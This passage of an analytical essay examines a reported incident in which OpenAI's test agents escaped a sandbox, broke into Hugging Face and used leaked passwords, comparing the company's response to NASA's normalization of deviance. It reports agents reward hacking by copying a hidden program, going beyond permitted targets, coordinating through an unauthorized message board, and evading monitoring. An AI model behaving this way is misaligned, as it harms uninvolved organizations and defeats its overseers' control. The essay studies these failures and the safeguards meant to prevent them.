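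The timing of policy revisions will also be hard to interpret. If a laboratory revised its policy four times a year, in an industry with a safety incident every month and a rival's launch every fortnight, every revision would closely follow both an incident and a launch. Coders would have to rely on the content of the changes and the company's stated reasons, which can be ambiguous. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it also said the incident had shown how urgent they were.

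Publicity also makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI learned anything about safety. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August, which could have given it reason to tighten its rules regardless. OpenAI's response to information that only it had is better evidence, though public policy documents would show very little of it. That response was mixed. In June its staff let the test continue. In early July they made real repairs and told the server software's maker about the flaw, but restarted testing two days after they discovered the takeover. OpenAI paused access to the model that had posted to GitHub before any public scandal.

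### Neglect, surprise or normalization

Vaughan's theory competes with other explanations of these incidents. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, published an essay on the incidents on 14 September. They observe that many AI safety researchers see a crisis of alignment, the effort to make a model itself behave as its developers intend, while security specialists mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions.

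Kapoor and Narayanan side with the security specialists on the intrusion. They think either known methods of control, meaning limits imposed from outside the model, or existing norms for governing an organization would have prevented it. But they don't think control is a solved problem, because more capable agents will defeat measures that work today. They want research into better controls, practical tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools.

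Neglect explains the state of the sandbox well. OpenAI had given many tests the same credentials for the shared server. Its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI had never applied those safeguards to its research systems, its staff had no earlier standard to drift away from, and the same may be true of Replit.

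OpenAI puts more weight on surprise. It writes that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that its agents used flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. Some surprise was reasonable. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they too underestimated how quickly AI's ability to attack computers would improve. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out whether its models could break into systems, and such a test needs a sandbox secure enough to contain models that can. Surprise also doesn't explain what happened after 26 May, because by then a team inside the company had seen agents reach the internet against the rules.

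Normalization fits the six weeks between that observation and the restart on 7 July better than anything earlier. People saw departures from the rules, treated each as a limited problem, and carried on. The behaviour may have seemed familiar to them. The agents were looking for answers to their test, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in a way nobody intended. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem in all of today's leading models. People may have treated an alert that led back to a cheating agent as another case of a known nuisance, much as NASA's managers classed new foam strikes as "in-family".

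That is a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking, because OpenAI's account doesn't include a reason for their decision. Six weeks is also very short compared with the years in which NASA accepted damaged seals and falling foam. Leaders who did not know about the message board cannot have come to see it as normal.

On present evidence, neglect and surprise explain how the agents got out, and structural secrecy explains much of the delay in stopping them. The responders' messages from 27 June and 5 to 7 July could show whether they had also lowered their standard. METR and Redwood Research were not asked to examine the responders' decisions.

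### Do the pauses count against normalization?

NASA kept launching with its O-ring problem unsolved, whereas OpenAI stopped training, delayed Astra, and permanently added monitoring that it estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Companies don't usually do this much to prevent an event they have come to see as normal. The pause over Astra is stronger evidence against normalization than the other pauses, because OpenAI's written policy had already committed it to stopping at that level of capability. OpenAI kept that commitment, whereas Mulloy repeatedly waived his launch constraint.

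Agents reached the internet again the day after the tests resumed in July, and another model did so about three weeks after the largest training run restarted in August. This recurrence does not by itself show normalization, because an organization can fail to fix a problem without having accepted it. It would be evidence of normalization if OpenAI had responded less each time, but its responses grew. In June OpenAI left the test unchanged, and in early July it replaced a server. In September it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models over an escape it described as limited and contained, whereas the July intrusion had damaged another company before OpenAI noticed.

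A subtler risk is that managers could come to treat an 11-day pause as an ordinary interruption to plan around, and an escape as its expected cause. In September the company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. This is probably realistic, but NASA's budget for replacing tiles was realistic too, and it helped make foam damage routine.

Whether this happens depends on what OpenAI requires before it restarts. It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, which is not a measurable condition. After its own agents had attacked the new defences, the company said, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, that it had found no easy way for them to get online unnoticed. This is weaker than saying that there is no way out. It may be the strongest claim anyone can honestly make about a complex computer system, and the tests did lead to repairs. But the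 sandbox was originally supposed to keep agents off the internet altogether, so OpenAI would be lowering its standard if it adopted the weaker wording.

OpenAI also cites a new test as evidence of progress. The test, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* and informed by the intrusion, measures whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the July intrusion, but the next accident may come from a different kind of task or from a research model, as one did in September.

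### The laboratories and the five questions

Since July, OpenAI has mostly compared its practice with its original rule against unauthorized internet access, or with a stricter one. Whether it also did so in the weeks before that depends on what its responders considered ordinary behaviour in a test.

OpenAI understands the causes of its agents' behaviour better than NASA understood its foam problem. It attributes the behaviour to tasks that were impossible to complete, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages that drew in other agents. It also found that its own training had made the behaviour worse. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the intrusion. OpenAI had removed most of the reward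 hacks it knew about, but had missed this one.

OpenAI's new rule for alerts sets the clearest condition for halting work in any of the AI cases. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would now need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop. NASA's engineers had no such rule during Columbia's last flight. However, OpenAI's own staff still apply the rule, and they answer to the company that wants the training run finished. The Columbia investigators tried to end that kind of arrangement at NASA by proposing an independent technical authority.

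OpenAI knew that running ExploitGym without its usual safeguards was an exception. It had a good reason, because it could not otherwise measure what the models could do. The message board was also an exception, but nobody had authorized it, and the people in charge did not know about it.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's models, and neither had the customer of the cloud company Modal whose software the agents used as a staging post, or the people whose leaked passwords they obtained. By 23 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, after the fact, of unauthorized activity by its agents.
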